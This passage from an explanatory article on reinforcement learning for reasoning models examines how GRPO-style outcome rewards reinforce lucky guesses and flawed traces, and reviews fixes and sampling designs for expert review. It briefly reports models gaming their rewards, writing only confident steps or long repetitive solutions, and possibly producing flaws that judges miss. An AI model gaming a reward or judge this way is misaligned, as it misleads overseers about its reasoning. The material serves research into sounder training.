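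| Correct rollouts | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout | Total for the correct rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 3.87 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 3.87 |

The advantages in a group add up to zero, so a lone correct rollout gets a large weight to balance 15 wrong ones. This is useful if the rollout contains a rare piece of good reasoning. But Wang, Basu and colleagues point out that a lucky guess gets the same weight, because the formula uses only the counts of correct and wrong rollouts.

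A group of rollouts still has the largest total effect on training when half of them are correct. Lone successes matter most when many questions are so hard that the model rarely gets them right, and correct answers to those questions are also the most likely to be luck.

### Does training favour sound reasoning anyway?

Wen and colleagues prove that it does on average if α, the success rate of sound reasoning, is greater than β, that of unsound reasoning. Let μ be the question's accuracy and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, a sound rollout has an expected advantage of (α − μ)/σ and an unsound one has (β − μ)/σ. Substituting μ = qα + (1 − q)β, where q is the probability that a rollout is sound, gives

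sound: (1 − q)(α − β)/σ

unsound: −q(α − β)/σ

When α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative. Wen and colleagues assume a large group, but the signs are the same for a group of any size. A rollout's soundness affects its advantage only through its reward, so the type that succeeds more often has the higher average advantage, and the two averages must balance to zero.

On the hard question used earlier (q = 0.1, α = 1 and β = 0.25), for example, a thousand rollouts include 100 sound successes, 225 lucky successes and 675 failures. Every correct rollout has an advantage of 1.44, so training reinforces more than twice as many lucky traces as sound ones. But all the failures come from unsound reasoning, and each has an advantage of −0.69, so the average advantage of unsound rollouts is −0.16.

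So the theorem relies on failed guesses to cancel out the lucky ones. That is plausible if their traces look alike, because lowering the probability of 675 failed guesses should also make the 225 lucky ones less likely. It is less plausible for unsound methods that seldom fail.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 rollouts on a four-option question, 400 contain sound reasoning and 380 of them are right, 200 contain recalled answers and all are right, and 400 are blind guesses and 100 of them are right. Then α is 0.95 and β is 0.5, so the theorem applies, and unsound rollouts have an average advantage of −0.39. But that average combines −0.92 for guesses with +0.69 for recalled answers. The average for sound reasoning is +0.58, so training favours recall more than sound reasoning.

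Wen and colleagues acknowledge that α may not always exceed β, because a model can have biases that happen to produce right answers, and training could then reinforce those biases. They also note that the theorem covers only the questions used in training.

An average is also a poor guide to any one group. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) analyses a method for training agents that compares actions taken from the same situation. Suppose an agent takes a good action seven times and succeeds five times, then takes a bad action once and gets lucky. The mean reward is 0.75, so before any rescaling the bad action has an advantage of +0.25, while the good one averages −0.04. If the bad action works only one time in five, its advantage is −0.63 when it fails and averages about −0.45 over many such groups. The error averages out only if training samples the bad action often enough.

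Studies that tracked the spurious share during ordinary outcome training disagree about whether it falls:

| Study | Model | Problems | Spurious share before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schumann and Riezler | Llama 3 1B | AQuA | 53% | 36% |
| Schumann and Riezler | Llama 3 1B | MATH, as multiple choice | 54% | 54% |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Training problems | About 30% | About 30% |
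| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Different sets before and after | 26% | 8% |

The last two rows start from the same model but use different judges and problems, and the problems in the last row also changed between the two measurements. When Wen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, the fraction of correct answers with sound traces rose steadily from the start. After 180 steps the model got most of the easier questions right nearly every time, but many of those answers still had flawed traces.

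A constant spurious share doesn't contradict the theorem. If accuracy rises from 40% to 60% and 30% of correct answers are spurious throughout, sound successes rise from 28% to 42% of all attempts, and spurious successes rise from 12% to 18%. If α is 1, β rises from 0.17 to 0.31, so the unsound reasoning that remains reaches the right answer more often. Wen and colleagues had expected β to fall during training.

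### Giving lucky answers less weight

Schumann and Riezler also used solvability to change the training weights. They started from a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a correct rollout has an advantage of 1 − p, and multiplied that advantage by the question's solvability. The table below shows the weights on each correct rollout for a five-option question with 32 rollouts. Only comparisons within a column matter.

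| Correct rollouts | GRPO | Without the division | Multiplied by solvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.57 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 3.11 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 2.08 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 31 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The largest weight now goes to questions that the model gets right about a third of the time. An experiment by Schumann and Riezler supports this choice. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on sets of 2,000 correct traces, grouped by how many of 32 attempts at the question were right. The model improved most with traces from questions of intermediate difficulty, and least with traces from questions that were almost always or almost never answered correctly.

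Training the small Llama model on AQuA with the new weights instead of the unadjusted ones raised the share of correct answers that were sound from 63.7% to 65.0% on AQuA, from 46.3% to 50.0% on MATH, and from 71.2% to 73.5% on GSM8K. Accuracy rose by less than one point on each. The adjusted model was also less likely to get at least one right answer in four attempts, probably because its answers varied less. The adjustment gives almost no weight to a sound trace that is one of only three successes in 32 attempts.

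Wang, Basu and colleagues instead give every correct rollout a weight of 1, however many others are correct. To keep the total at zero, they give each wrong rollout a weight of minus the number of correct rollouts divided by the number of wrong ones. Among 16 rollouts, a lone success then has a weight of 1 instead of the 3.87 it has in GRPO, but a lone failure has a weight of −15 instead of −3.87. If that failure was sound reasoning followed by the wrong letter, training will strongly discourage that reasoning.

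With a Qwen model of half a billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 34.2% to 36.6%. Accuracy rose on two multiple-choice benchmarks, from 29.5% to 35.4% on AQuA and from 65.6% to 71.9% on SAT mathematics. It fell from 56.6% to 53.6% on MATH-500, which has open-ended answers, and hardly changed on GSM8K. These results fit the theory that lucky guesses do more harm on multiple-choice questions.

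These gains are less certain than they look, partly because Wang, Basu and colleagues report the checkpoint from each run with the best average on these same benchmarks, which favours lucky fluctuations. Another GRPO variant, DAPO, reached an average of 36.3% without the constant weight. But their method stayed ahead of GRPO on AQuA and SAT mathematics for most of the training run, so the difference probably isn't due to one lucky checkpoint. They measured only final answers, so their results don't show whether the model guessed less.

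### Rewarding the reasoning itself

Weighting questions differently can't separate a lucky trace from a sound one on the same question, so Mang and colleagues score each trace. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a rubric for every problem, with criteria such as checking that a divisor isn't zero or deriving a formula instead of testing a few cases. They train a 4-billion-parameter model to score traces against the rubric from 0 to 10, and use that score in place of the outcome reward.

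After training on about 9,000 problems, the rubric-trained model was given 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. For 62.6% of the problems, it produced at least one solution that Gemini accepted as correct and sound. The outcome-trained model did so for 26.7%, or about 11 fewer of the 30 problems.

Across the test solutions, miracle steps, where the right result appears without a derivation, fell from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to longer solutions, which contain more steps that can go wrong.

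Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the examples for the reward model and judged the results, so the gains may partly reflect Gemini's biases. Human annotators checked its judgements on solutions from both models and found no bias toward the rubric-trained one, which makes this less likely. But even among solutions to which the reward model gave a full 10 points, 17.6% were spurious.

Ding and colleagues use a simpler penalty. A correct rollout gets a reward of 1 if it is sound and 0 if it is flawed, and a wrong rollout gets −1. Training then encourages flawed successes only when the group's mean reward is below 0. With 3 sound, 3 flawed and 10 wrong rollouts, the mean is −0.44, so flawed successes become more likely. With 10 sound, 3 flawed and 3 wrong, the mean is +0.44, so they become less likely.

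They chose this design because correct answers with flawed reasoning seemed to help early in training. When they treated these answers as wrong from the start, the model improved more slowly at first but did better later. With the milder penalty, accuracy rose, the share of spurious correct answers fell, and training took less than 20% longer.

A more detailed reward backfired when Ding and colleagues scored traces by the fraction of steps before the first error. The model learned to write only the steps it was confident about and skip the rest. Ye and colleagues had a similar problem when they added process reward model (PRM) scores to the outcome reward. Their 7-billion-parameter model wrote long, repetitive solutions and averaged 47.3% accuracy, compared with 49.9% for GRPO.

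Using the PRM only to choose which rollouts to train on worked better. Sampling more rollouts than needed and keeping the correct ones with the highest PRM scores raised accuracy to 51.7%. In a sample where 26% of correct answers were flawed, discarding the lower-scoring half removed 66% of the flawed ones, so about 18% of the remaining answers were flawed. After training, Claude found flaws in 6% of correct answers, compared with 8% for GRPO.

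Qian and colleagues cut each rollout after 90% of its reasoning, sample eight continuations and use the fraction that are correct as the reward, so they don't need a separate judge. In the invented data set, this would lower the reward for a blind guess from 1 to about 0.25. A recalled answer that the model nearly always reproduces would keep most of its reward, and so would a faulty argument that always reaches the correct answer.

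This roughly doubles the compute needed to generate rollouts. It raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model on the 2026 AIME to 95.4%, compared with 91.5% for GRPO, but made no difference on one of two coding benchmarks. Cutting after 25% of the reasoning or earlier made the model worse than before training, because the reward mostly measured how hard the question was. With a cut at 99%, the text before the cut often already contained the answer, and accuracy on the 2026 AIME was only 90.6%.

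### Choosing which traces to read

Researchers can also combine the methods, using guessing models to find suspicious traces and having people read a random sample to estimate the spurious share. Ding and colleagues found that flawed successes were most common on questions the model rarely got right, so success rates are a reasonable guide to which traces to check.

To see how much this helps, suppose that 200 of the 1,000 invented answers are on questions with a success rate close to chance, and that 130 of those 200 are spurious (80 guesses, 20 recalled answers and 30 faulty arguments). The other 800 answers include the remaining 170 spurious successes. An expert who reads the traces of those 200 answers will find 130 spurious ones, compared with about 60 in a random 200.

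But using only those 200 traces would overestimate the overall share, at 65%. The expert also has to read a random sample from the other 800 and weight each group's result by the group's size. Reading 100 traces in total, split between the two groups to minimize the standard error, gives a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for a simple random sample of 100. The improvement is small because more than half of the spurious successes, 170 of 300, are on questions that don't look suspicious.

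Dividing the traces by the judge's flags works better. In the example, 210 of the 280 flagged answers are spurious, as are 90 of the 720 unflagged ones. If the expert reads about 34 flagged traces and 66 unflagged ones, chosen at random from each group, the standard error falls to 3.6 points. A simple random sample would need about 160 readings to match that. The estimate also doesn't rely on error rates from another study, because the expert's readings show how often the judge is wrong on these traces.

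A practical design would therefore have four steps:

1. Sample repeated attempts at each question and calculate how far its success rate is above chance.
2. Have a model judge every trace with a correct answer.
3. Have experts read random samples of flagged and unflagged traces, and weight the results by the size of each group.
4. Spend any remaining expert time on flagged traces from questions with success rates near chance, and leave these extra readings out of the estimate.

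If the judge's scores also serve as a training reward, experts need to read a new sample after training. A model that has learned to skip uncertain steps, as in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, may produce flaws that the judge misses more often than before.
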